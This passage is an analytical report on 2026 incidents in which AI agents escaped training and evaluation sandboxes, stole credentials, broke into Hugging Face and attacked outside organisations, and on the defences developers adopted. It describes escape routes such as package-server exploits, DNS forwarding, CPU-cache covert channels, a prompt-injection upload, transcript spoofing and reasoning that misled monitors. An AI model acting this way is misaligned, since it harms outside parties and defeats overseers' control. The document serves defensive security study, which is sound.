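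That isolation also did not protect anyone outside Modal. Agents used the container to query other companies' services with stolen credentials and to relay traffic for other runs. On 12 July they enrolled it in Hugging Face's VPN, which made a Modal customer's test application a device on Hugging Face's internal network. Isolation between customers keeps a compromised application from harming others on the platform, but it doesn't protect the rest of the internet unless the platform also restricts the connections the application can open.

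### What the platform secures and what the customer secures

Cloud companies usually divide security duties by who controls what. The platform secures what customers cannot see or change, such as the physical servers, the programs that process uploads, and the barriers between customers. Customers are responsible for what they put on the platform, including their code, the secrets it needs, and who may use it.

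By this division, Hugging Face was entirely responsible for the dataset flaws and the workers' excessive permissions, which its users could not have known about or fixed. A malicious upload does not excuse the platform, because any platform that accepts files from the public has to expect some to be malicious.

Modal correctly said that its customer was responsible for the unauthenticated application, since the customer wrote the code and chose to publish it without a login. But a platform can still guard against customers' mistakes. It could make customers confirm that they want strangers to run code in a container, or block most outgoing connections from such a container until the customer asks for them. These measures would annoy customers who have good reasons to run a public service, and some customers would click through a warning without reading it. Restricting connections by default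 seems better because it still helps when the customer has misjudged the risk.

Tailscale was less defensive than Modal. The agents had used a valid key that Hugging Face had stored with 135 others, and had found no flaw in Tailscale's VPN. Tailscale nevertheless wrote that it should have been able to prevent the misuse, and that "Their intrusion is our intrusion". It also questioned why a reusable, long-lived key had to exist, and wrote that such keys are standard practice because the alternatives take work to set up.

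This is partly marketing, since Tailscale sells a product that it says would have kept the agents from reading the keys. But it also admits an unsolved weakness. Tailscale can tie a device's identity to a security chip so that nobody can copy it to another machine, but it had to turn this off by default on Linux and Windows because of problems with some users' hardware. Tailscale acknowledges that this protection would not have stopped the theft of the enrolment key in July. Still, its wider point is sound. Most customers keep the default settings, so a supplier that chooses an unsafe default shares responsibility for the consequences, even if its contract says otherwise.

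Responsibility for a leaked user token is the hardest to assign. The user makes the mistake by publishing it, and no platform can stop people from pasting secrets into files. Yet the platform decides what a token permits and how long it lasts, and can cancel one immediately. In this case the platform was also hosting the 14 leaked credentials in a public dataset. Agents had been finding exposed Hugging Face tokens since 13 May, so the July exposure was not an isolated case.

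It seems reasonable to hold users responsible for keeping tokens private, and platforms responsible for limiting the damage when some users inevitably fail. A platform then has a stronger duty for tokens it issued than for passwords to unrelated services that appear in its files.

The agents probably could have managed without the leaked tokens, however. The tokens gave them accounts for uploading datasets, but anyone can open an account on a public platform. Cancelling all 14 tokens would have slowed the agents down and kept them from misusing the owners' accounts, but anyone else who uploaded a malicious dataset could still have exploited the loading flaws.

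### Hugging Face's repairs and what other platforms can do

Hugging Face closed both ways in, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened its admission controls and improved its alerts. It now blocks every container from reaching the cloud metadata service. Delinea considers this the most valuable repair, partly because it requires only a change of settings, not a new product.

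Blocking the metadata service would have made it much harder to get from a worker to its server. It would not have prevented the first loss, because the worker's own settings contained cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date. The agents later used that password to enter the internal database. The harm from a flaw that discloses files depends on which secrets it can expose, so the stronger measure is to give processing workers no standing credentials, meaning credentials that stay valid even when there is no work to do.

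A worker still has to fetch the file and save the result. The platform can give the worker a credential that works for one dataset and expires within minutes. Alternatively, as Tailscale recommends, a separate server can add the credential to each approved request, so that the worker never holds it. An agent that controls the worker can still misuse the requests the server approves, but it cannot copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

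trackr.live makes a similar point about signing keys. Keeping the key in specialised hardware prevents theft, but a compromised program with unlimited permission to request signatures can get all the forged tokens it wants. Something has to check what each token says before signing it. Replacing a stolen key, as Hugging Face did, also takes effect gradually. Each service that accepts the tokens may keep a stored copy of the old verification key, and a forged token goes on working there until the copy is refreshed or the token expires. A company that has never worked out how long this takes cannot know when an intruder's access has ended.

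The most thorough measure is to process each upload in its own isolated machine and destroy the machine afterwards. An attacker whose file took over the machine would find no other customer's data on it and would lose access when it was destroyed. This costs money and delays previews, but DeepSeek already creates millions of isolated machines a day, which suggests that large platforms could afford it. Smaller platforms could process only the file types they can handle safely and show no preview for the rest.

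Disposable workers also need tight network rules, and ordinary ones may not be enough. At Hugging Face, the agents sent commands to the workers through a public dataset on the platform and collected the results there. A rule that allowed the platform's own storage but blocked the rest of the internet would have left this channel open, because strangers can write to that storage. Each worker should be able to read only the dataset it is processing and write only to the location meant for its result.

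Admission controls limit the damage if an agent gets further. In Hugging Face's account, the agents took over their first server by creating a container with full access to its host, and a rule against such containers would have blocked that step. OpenAI instead describes an agent entering an existing container that had this access. Admission controls do not affect running containers, so platforms also have to reduce the number of privileged containers and restrict who can enter them.

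Finally, platforms can search public files for leaked tokens, cancel any they find and tell the owners. This is one of the easier measures, because a platform knows what its own tokens look like. It works best on tokens leaked through carelessness, but the agents disguised much of what they stole. noze reports that investigators recovered only a quarter of the secrets in the logs with a plain search, before they reproduced the encryption. A scanner might well have found the 14 user credentials, which nobody had tried to hide, and missed the production credentials that the agents later concealed in public datasets.

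## Isolating code, networks and credentials

Most of Hugging Face's repairs removed access that its workers had never needed. AI developers can similarly restrict a sandbox before an agent starts work in it, by limiting which kernel the agent's code can attack, which machines it can contact, which credentials it can use and who can load the model. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of these protections before July 2026. Adding more helps only if one weak component cannot undo several at once.

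### A separate kernel for each run

*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox design for coding agents on Apple computers, classifies sandboxes by whether their boundary lies in the host's kernel, a programming language's runtime, or a separate kernel. Containers rely on the host's kernel and are still the most common way to run agents' code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Virtual machines do not rely on the host's kernel, and since 20 July OpenAI has required a microVM for every workload in the environment where its incident began.

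In the July talk that The Stack reported, OpenAI's Abhishek Bhardwaj compared the options by what an attacker would have to break. With gVisor, the attacker has to compromise the substitute kernel and then the real kernel. He thought escaping from a microVM was much harder but not impossible.

Slow starts used to be a serious objection to virtual machines, but the commercial service E2B now starts a microVM in under 200 milliseconds. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a lighter sandbox that adds only about 5 milliseconds and needs no administrator rights. However, this sandbox shares the host's kernel, so it suits a programmer's own computer better than a test of a model's ability to attack kernels.

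Virtual machines have other drawbacks that have been harder to remove. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses a virtual machine for full isolation but switches to containers whenever an agent needs a graphics processor, because connecting one to a virtual machine was too awkward. Many AI research tasks need these processors. Virtual machines also hide what happens inside them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes business customers whose security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent. Anthropic lets them collect event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

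A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device defeats this measure. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI instructed agents to attack its defences, and that some escaped from hardened virtual machines. Two other agents communicated without escaping, although they were in separate virtual machines with no network or shared files. The machines ran on the same server, and the agents exchanged messages through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent pushed chosen data out, and the other measured how long the data took to load again. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) adds that in most of these tests the agents had hints about the approach or the encoding. Giving each run its own physical server would close this channel but would be enormously expensive at millions of runs a day. OpenAI added checks to its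 monitoring instead.

A virtual machine also protects less if it persists after its task ends. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a reused sandbox can carry data or tampering from one user's session into the next.

### Network rules that the agent cannot change

When outbound access is denied by default, a sandbox can open only the connections that someone has approved. If this rule had been enforced from outside Irregular's simulations, a wrong setting inside them would have done no harm. Keeping tests away from a company's own sensitive systems is a different protection. Anthropic ran the affected tests on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, which protected Anthropic but not the businesses its models attacked.

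The main drawback of closing the network is that somebody has to foresee every legitimate need. If they miss one, the agent faces a task it cannot complete, as with OpenAI's spreadsheet task in May. A developer who closes the network without checking which tasks still work may therefore give agents more reason to look for a way out.

Network isolation usually fails through the exceptions it allows. By September, OpenAI had cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training. On 20 September, an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, but its search tool returned nothing useful. It tried to reach search engines directly and failed. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the agent then found that the environment's domain name service was forwarding look-ups to the outside, and used them to question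 a public chatbot. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had fixed the same class of weakness in ChatGPT's sandbox. OpenAI now permits look-ups only for approved names and record types, and blocks the rest in two independent layers.

An approved destination can also allow actions that the person who approved it never intended. Cowork needs Anthropic's programming interface (API) to function, so its network rules allowed that connection. Outsiders reported an attack in which a malicious file carried hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only that the traffic was going to Anthropic. The company now describes each entry on a list of approved destinations as granting access to every function at that address, and it rejects requests that do not carry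 the session's own token.

Network rules also need protection from the code they restrict. Of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms, only two would still work if an agent gained administrator control inside the virtual machine. At OpenAI, the outbound controls that stopped an agent on 9 July were outside the machine it had taken over. Ten days later, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public connection points, changing the network boundary themselves. OpenAI has since blocked that function and now has two sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and another for the whole cluster.

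Two sets of rules take more work to maintain than one, and engineers may have to check both when a legitimate connection fails. The second set adds little protection if someone copies the same exception into both, or if an agent steals the credentials used to manage them.

### Removing or separating shared services

Even two sets of network rules will not stop an agent from exploiting a service that both permit. The surest remedy is to remove the service, as OpenAI did with its package server, but a training cluster still needs services to report measurements, keep logs and check identities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its attacking agents found flaws in "almost every one" of the services it had kept. The flaws gave the agents limited forms of internet access. Huxiu describes one case in which agents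 reached a blocked function of the measurement service and then had the service send requests to outside addresses, much as earlier agents had used the package server. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws, tightened the network rules and informed the suppliers.

Another option is to give each sandbox its own copy of the package cache, which the platform deletes after the run. This would have prevented the message board, since the agents that METR counted there were in separate sandboxes but shared one server. Private copies use more storage, and an agent could still reach the internet by tricking its copy into fetching outside pages. If developers fill each copy in advance and give it no outside connection, agents can't use it to message each other or reach the internet.

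Many companies will keep a shared package server because hundreds of programmers depend on it. GitLab advises them to block every function that installing packages doesn't require, including token renewal, and to let the server contact only the registries whose packages it serves. Blocking token renewal would have prevented the June takeover at OpenAI, and restricting the server's connections would have kept agents from reading most of the web through it. The public registries remain a risk because anyone can publish packages there, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI. GitLab also recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as though it were exposed to the internet.

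### Credentials and model weights

If each run has its own credential and the credential expires when the run ends, a stolen copy soon becomes useless and the logs show which run used it. OpenAI's shared package credential had neither property. The platform needs an extra service to issue these credentials, and they must last longer for long tasks. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a credential that lasted for one run could be valid for more than a day. An agent that steals the issuer's signing key can make new credentials, as OpenAI's agents did on 13 July.

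Developers can also keep the real credential out of the sandbox, as Tailscale recommends. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder, which a proxy on the host swaps for the real key in approved requests. The proxy also removes the key from any reply that contains it.

In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that looked routine but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instructions came from a legitimate user, so little indicated an attack. If a placeholder had replaced the real credentials, Claude would have had nothing valuable to send.

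The proxy then becomes an attractive target, since it holds the real keys and can read the traffic. Anthropic reports that gVisor and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, but that the network filter it wrote itself failed.

Restricting access to a model's weights protects against theft and against staff restarting a dangerous model without knowing its history. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the research model and related models into restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It had reported all workloads with these models shut down by 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July. Restrictions cover only the copies a company knows about, slow down researchers who need the weights, and do not contain an agent that is already running.

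### What makes layers independent

OpenAI's August report concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls, so that agents have to get past all of them at once.

Suppose that three layers stand between an agent and the internet, and that each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in one attempt is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

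Now suppose that all three rely on a shared component, which also fails once in 100 attempts and disables all of them when it does. The chance becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001, or about one in 100.

These figures are illustrative. A fourth independent layer would barely change the second result, because almost all of the risk comes from the shared component. Making that component ten times more reliable would cut the risk to about one in 1,000, and removing it would bring the risk back to one in a million.

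OpenAI's package server was a shared component of this kind. The sandbox kept code away from other machines, the network rules kept runs off the internet, and separate containers kept runs apart. All three had an exception for the package server, so an agent that exploited it did not have to break the sandbox or the network rules, and could tell other runs how to do the same.

The store that held OpenAI's passwords and keys was another such component. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from it, including the package server's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring. A barrier and the monitoring meant to detect its failure are not independent if the same store holds the keys to both.

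The one-in-a-million figure also applies only if the agent has to start again after every failure. If a broken layer stays broken and later agents can continue from there, they need about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in total, instead of a million. The message board and the lasting administrator accounts on the package server let OpenAI's agents work this way. Destroying each sandbox after its run and letting its credentials expire forces every agent to begin with all the layers intact.

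### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Anthropic began earlier, in April 2026, when its security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped building most new features until they met set criteria. The company blocked outbound traffic, retired shared internal services and old configurations, and tightened its sandboxes. Most teams had finished by early summer. The effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and this was where the incidents came to light in July.

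OpenAI made most of its changes after the break-in, and they delayed its model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from scored tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI paused frontier training again after the September incident and resumed on 1 October.

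The table separates finished changes from unfinished ones, going by the companies' own statements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes, done | MicroVMs for all workloads in the affected environment | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests |
| Network, done | No live internet in frontier training; two layers of network control | Outbound traffic blocked by default on its clusters |
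| Shared services, done | Package server removed | Some retired in the spring |
| Credentials, done | Shared package credential withdrawn; fewer standing privileges | Fewer accounts with standing access |
| Weights, done | Research model's weights in restricted storage | Fewer accounts with standing access |
| Unfinished in August | Isolating or replacing the remaining services; moving paused workloads to the new environment | Correcting sandbox misconfigurations found in its internal tests; reviewing training environments that remained paused |
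| Open-ended | Continuous attacks on its own defences by its models | Rules for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards |

OpenAI's August report lists its measures under "Changes made" but describes many as still in progress. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, likewise says the company "is implementing" more isolated sandboxes. The September incident, less than a month later, is a reason to read such lists cautiously. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the later fixes.

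OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the most recent account, describes network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. This probably means only that the models can't reach the internet, since OpenAI said in October that running and monitoring its experiments still required some outside connections.

Commentators disagree about whether this kind of isolation can be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. But the chief executive of the software vendor Coder argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that the July incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. That is probably true of the July incident, because OpenAI had made exceptions for its package server.

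The October tests favour the researchers, however. OpenAI's agents attacked an environment that the company had spent months strengthening, and they still found zero-day flaws. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a good result, but it depends on the monitoring as well as the sandbox, and OpenAI now says that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone.

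### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Cyber tests must by default run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys must stay outside it. Evaluators must confirm this configuration before each evaluation. The practices also cover live monitoring and the wording of prompts. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally, and it has resumed outside tests under them.

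These rules would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environments if someone had checked every path out of the simulation. They leave one opening, the API. The attack on Cowork used an approved connection to Anthropic, and keeping the evaluator's key outside does not stop an agent from using a different key that it finds or receives. Whatever adds the real key to each request should also refuse requests that arrive with a different key.

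### Realism and isolation

Most of these restrictions make tests less realistic. A human attacker downloads tools, searches for known flaws and reads documentation, and AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could do the same. An agent that fails because it lacks a common tool may look safer than it is, and its developer may then release it with weak safeguards. Training has a similar problem, because models that will browse the web and operate applications for customers need to practise those tasks.

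The opposing argument is that every connection added for realism gives a model another way out. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI accepts that the internet is useful for teaching these skills, but worries that a capable, misaligned agent could affect systems outside the company's control. OpenAI has concluded that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Its models now use what it calls an offline world, a large collection of saved and indexed web pages. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that they also work in simulated internet environments.

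Developers have several options between a bare sandbox and the open internet:

| Option | What the agent can do | What the test loses | Remaining way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed package set | Install approved software | Tools that nobody foresaw | Flaws in the package store, if it has an outside connection |
| Saved web pages | Search and read | Recent pages and most live services | Flaws in the system that supplies the pages |
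| Simulated network | Attack machines and use applications | The variety of real systems | Simulated machines with their own internet connection |
| Live pages through a controlled cache | Read the current web | Relatively little | Websites that accept uploads or run visitors' code |

A fixed package set is probably enough for ordinary programming tasks. Saved pages suit research and browsing, and simulated networks suit tests of attack skills, though Irregular's case shows that a network described as simulated may not be closed. The live cache is much riskier than it looks, since OpenAI's agents used theirs in May to set up a relay on Hugging Face.

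Mythos 5 and Anthropic's research model each attacked real organisations after deciding that the real internet was a copy. Training a model in a convincing imitation of the internet may give it more reason to make the same mistake. This is speculation, but developers could test for it, and the possibility is a reason to train models to respect other people's systems even when they think those systems are fake.

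Developers' conditions for allowing live access are still vague. Anthropic will consider it for outside tests of unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop runs that leave the permitted scope. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said which safeguards would be enough. Anthropic's condition is clearer but hard to meet. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. Live access is also easier to justify for a small evaluation than for training, where a rare failure has far more chances to occur, but agents misbehaved even in AISI's fairly small evaluation.

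Some critics want to go further by physically disconnecting the machines, which engineers call air-gapping. Keirstead, the critic of OpenAI's caching server, also told The Stack that high-security tests normally use a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that research teams would have to be stationed at data centres around the world, and doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. His objection is persuasive for whole data centres but weaker for a small cluster that runs only cyber tests, because a developer could load the tasks, packages and model in advance and send the results out through a diode.

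By October the largest developers were moving towards isolation. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

### Guidance from outside the companies

A company that wants to know whether its sandbox is good enough has few outside standards to consult. Coder's chief executive reviewed the best-known frameworks and found none that grades the containment of a single sandbox. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers how organisations manage AI risk in general. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, lists threats to agents and ways to reduce them. RAND, a research institute, defines five levels of security, but they are for protecting model weights from theft. The open-source Kubernetes project does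 offer a standard component, Agent Sandbox, for running untrusted code written by models.

The closest thing to a grading system is a community proposal from March 2026, which was still under review in October. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including computing, files, network and credentials, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. A control scores 1 if the code inside can ignore it, and 2 if the code cannot get around it but an operator could change it. It scores 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if the barrier is structural.

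This scale would expose some common mistakes. A network setting that programs can ignore scores only 1, however carefully someone has configured it. But scoring each layer separately can miss a component that several layers share. OpenAI's outbound controls would have scored fairly well in July, even though the package server provided a way around them.

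## Testing and monitoring the boundary

Grades for each layer describe the sandbox its operators think they have. Irregular's customers mistakenly believed their tests were offline, and OpenAI mistakenly believed in July that it had fixed its package server. Operators can find such mistakes by attacking the boundary before a run and monitoring it during the run.

### Checking the routes out

The simplest check is to set up a machine on the internet, try to reach it from inside the sandbox, and see whether a connection arrives. It also helps to open a path deliberately once and confirm that the machine records the connection, because a broken probe and a closed network both leave no record.

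An operator has to test for internet access from every machine the agent might come to control and with every credential it might find. A single test from the agent's own container is not enough, since three of the four models in Anthropic's incidents got online by other routes. The tests should cover DNS lookups as well as web traffic, and the connections of every service the sandbox can contact.

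Test results go out of date quickly. OpenAI observes that accidental gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls still work. Anthropic requires evaluators to confirm the configuration before every evaluation, which would catch a setting changed since the last evaluation.

### Asking the model to escape

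Scripted checks find only the escape routes that somebody thought of, so Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration for mistakes. Then it tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally the whole test runs inside a second sandbox.

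The second sandbox is there in case the model escapes the first. It adds little protection if both run on the same software, since one flaw could then open both. Evaluators also need to test the sandboxes with the same model they plan to evaluate, because a weaker one might miss a flaw that the stronger one would find.

Anthropic has used its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. After the July incidents, it also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the monitors found no model that had broken out to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find various misconfigurations that models had used inside the boundary. OpenAI used a great deal of computing power in its own exercise in October and found much more.

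If the model finds nothing, this is weaker evidence than a success. A few attempts can fail by chance, so Anthropic recommends probing at length before an evaluation with hundreds or thousands of runs. A capable model might also hold back. Anthropic expects that future models may recognise when someone is testing them and behave better than usual.

### Tasks that no model has solved

A sandbox is under more strain when the agent inside it cannot finish its task by permitted means. OpenAI reviewed many attempts at ExploitGym and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

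(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Reverse causation is very unlikely, because nothing an agent wrote on the board could make its task harder. METR also found from the agents' transcripts that agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

The correlation does not show that impossibility alone was the cause, since "unsolved" includes tasks that are merely very hard. Agents that fail also keep working after successful ones stop, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work, so some of the effect may come from the extra time. Most agents with an unsolved task probably never joined. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if it spread the tasks evenly, more than 4,000 had an unsolved one, but only about 1,200 agents took part in the board, including some whose tasks were solvable.

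Anthropic's cases suggest the same conclusion, with the same uncertainty. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 had both lost their targets before they looked elsewhere, but Opus 4.7's target was still running when the model stopped pursuing it.

Experiments can separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model. Anthropic built simulated tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that no model could complete without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. Sonnet 4.6 attempted this in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A task that can't be completed inside the sandbox can lead a model to look for a way out, but whether it does depends heavily on its training.

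It also depends on whether the model has a working way to give up, as the replays of the research model showed. When a replay began later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time, compared with 100% when the replay began earlier. The option apparently works best before the model starts building a case for continuing.

An evaluator can confirm that a task is solvable by running a known solution in the finished environment. The evaluator should also check that the target stays available throughout the longest run and that the command for giving up works. Confirming solvability is harder for ExploitGym because, as METR points out, it is not always easy to tell whether a flaw can support an attack. Dropping all 198 tasks would remove the ones most likely to reveal a jump in capability. A developer could reasonably keep them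 if it tells the agent that some tasks may be impossible and lets it stop without a penalty.

Models may then stop too soon. Anthropic trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure. It had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and employees preferred a version trained without them. Anthropic released that version, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, training with more tasks of this general kind substantially reduced the model's biased reasoning.

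### Instructions instead of claims

Anthropic's guidance contrasts two sentences that an evaluator might put in a prompt: "You do not have internet access" and "You should not access the internet". If a misconfiguration leaves internet access open, the first sentence is false, and believing it gives an agent a reason to conclude that any website it reaches is part of the simulation, as two of Anthropic's models did. The second sentence still applies whether or not the agent has access.

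A prompt should also name the permitted targets and actions, because the model may never check what is permitted. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model's reasoning included questions about who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had authorised the access and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it had no permission, so it could evidently work this out when asked.

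Evaluators probably need to repeat the instruction in long runs, because even one turn of Mythos 5's own activity weakened a reminder considerably in Anthropic's replays. Test software could insert a reminder at regular intervals, though nobody has shown that reminders would remain as effective after many repetitions.

An AI agent can disregard its instructions, so instructions alone do not enforce a boundary. METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

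### Signals during a run

Monitoring starts with the network and the host. A machine that contacts many others in quick succession might trigger a network alert, and a program that suddenly gains administrator rights might trigger a host alert. Alerts like these from OpenAI's security tools gave the company its two most useful early warnings, one about scanning inside the research network on 27 June and one about unusual identity requests on 19 July. The company is now collecting the same basic records across all its research environments and installing more sensors on the hosts.

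Such alerts are hard to interpret during a cyber test, in which the agent is supposed to scan machines and gain privileges. Decoys, which OpenAI calls deception-based tripwires, can help. A decoy is something no legitimate task needs, such as a false password in a file or a server that does nothing. Anyone who uses it is almost certainly out of bounds, so it should produce few false alarms. In a capture-the-flag test, the decoy has to be outside the simulated network, because the agent is meant to try any password it finds inside. Decoys detect only agents that touch them, and agents that share a message board could warn one another about them.

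Automated review looks at what the agent is doing and why. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four layers, which spends little computing power on most activity and more on anything suspicious:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent reasoning and its use of tools.
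3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the full record and can run code to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI's reviewer model also checks a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the probes missed 20 separate pieces of bad activity in a run, the sample would include at least one of them about 64% of the time. The riskiest work, including the reinforcement learning of frontier models, goes straight to the reviewer model.

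The layers are necessary because real cases are rare. Suppose a monitor catches every real case and raises a false alarm in one run per 1,000. In a set like the one Anthropic searched, with six affected runs among 141,006, it would raise about 147 alarms, 141 of them false. People who see that many false alarms start to dismiss real ones. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where reviewers wrongly dismissed some flawed training environments that automated monitors had flagged.

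### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning often reveals an intention before any action does, but it can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested this on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, using one of its monitors that review transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

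Monitors should still read the reasoning. In the research model's incident, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The actions alone looked like an ordinary test. Reviewing each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught both cases, but would have required more computing and produced more false alarms.

Reasoning is also useful only as long as models keep writing down what they are doing. If training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally done this. It later built a classifier to detect escape attempts during training, and modified it to avoid teaching the model to evade detection.

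Agents may tamper with the record as well. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter their transcripts to deceive the program that scored their tests. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale spoofing, in which the command that ran differed from the one the agent appeared to run. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile completely, but checking transcripts against network and host records that the agent cannot reach is safer either way.

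### Stopping the run

How quickly a monitor has to work depends on how quickly the harm happens. At Hugging Face, the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one worker to control of several clusters, so an alarm within an hour would have left time to intervene. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems in less than an hour. Only a monitor that acted before publication would have prevented this.

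When Anthropic's new classifier detects that a model is aggressively probing its environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because a blocked agent may try again. In Anthropic's tests with auto mode, a feature of its programming tool Claude Code that refuses dangerous actions but lets the agent continue, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by attempting something similar.

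OpenAI relies more on people. Under its August plan, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. This approach prevents one false alarm from destroying a long run, but a fast attack could finish within that hour.

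Automatic stopping should also be tested before it is needed. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, although a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

The coverage of monitoring matters as much as its speed. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during the July evaluations. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, an outside review by METR in October 2026 found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

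### Replaying old incidents

Developers can run a new safeguard on the record of a past incident to see whether it would have helped. OpenAI's August report estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, the company reported more precisely that the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

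The October figures fit the known timeline poorly. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's server first disclosed its settings. An alert half an hour after the agents got online would have come about three days before that disclosure. OpenAI's replay probably measures time from a later event, perhaps the takeover of the virtual machines on 9 July. If so, it does not show whether the monitors would have noticed the first exit.

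Anthropic tested several existing safeguards against three of its incidents and published the failures too:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
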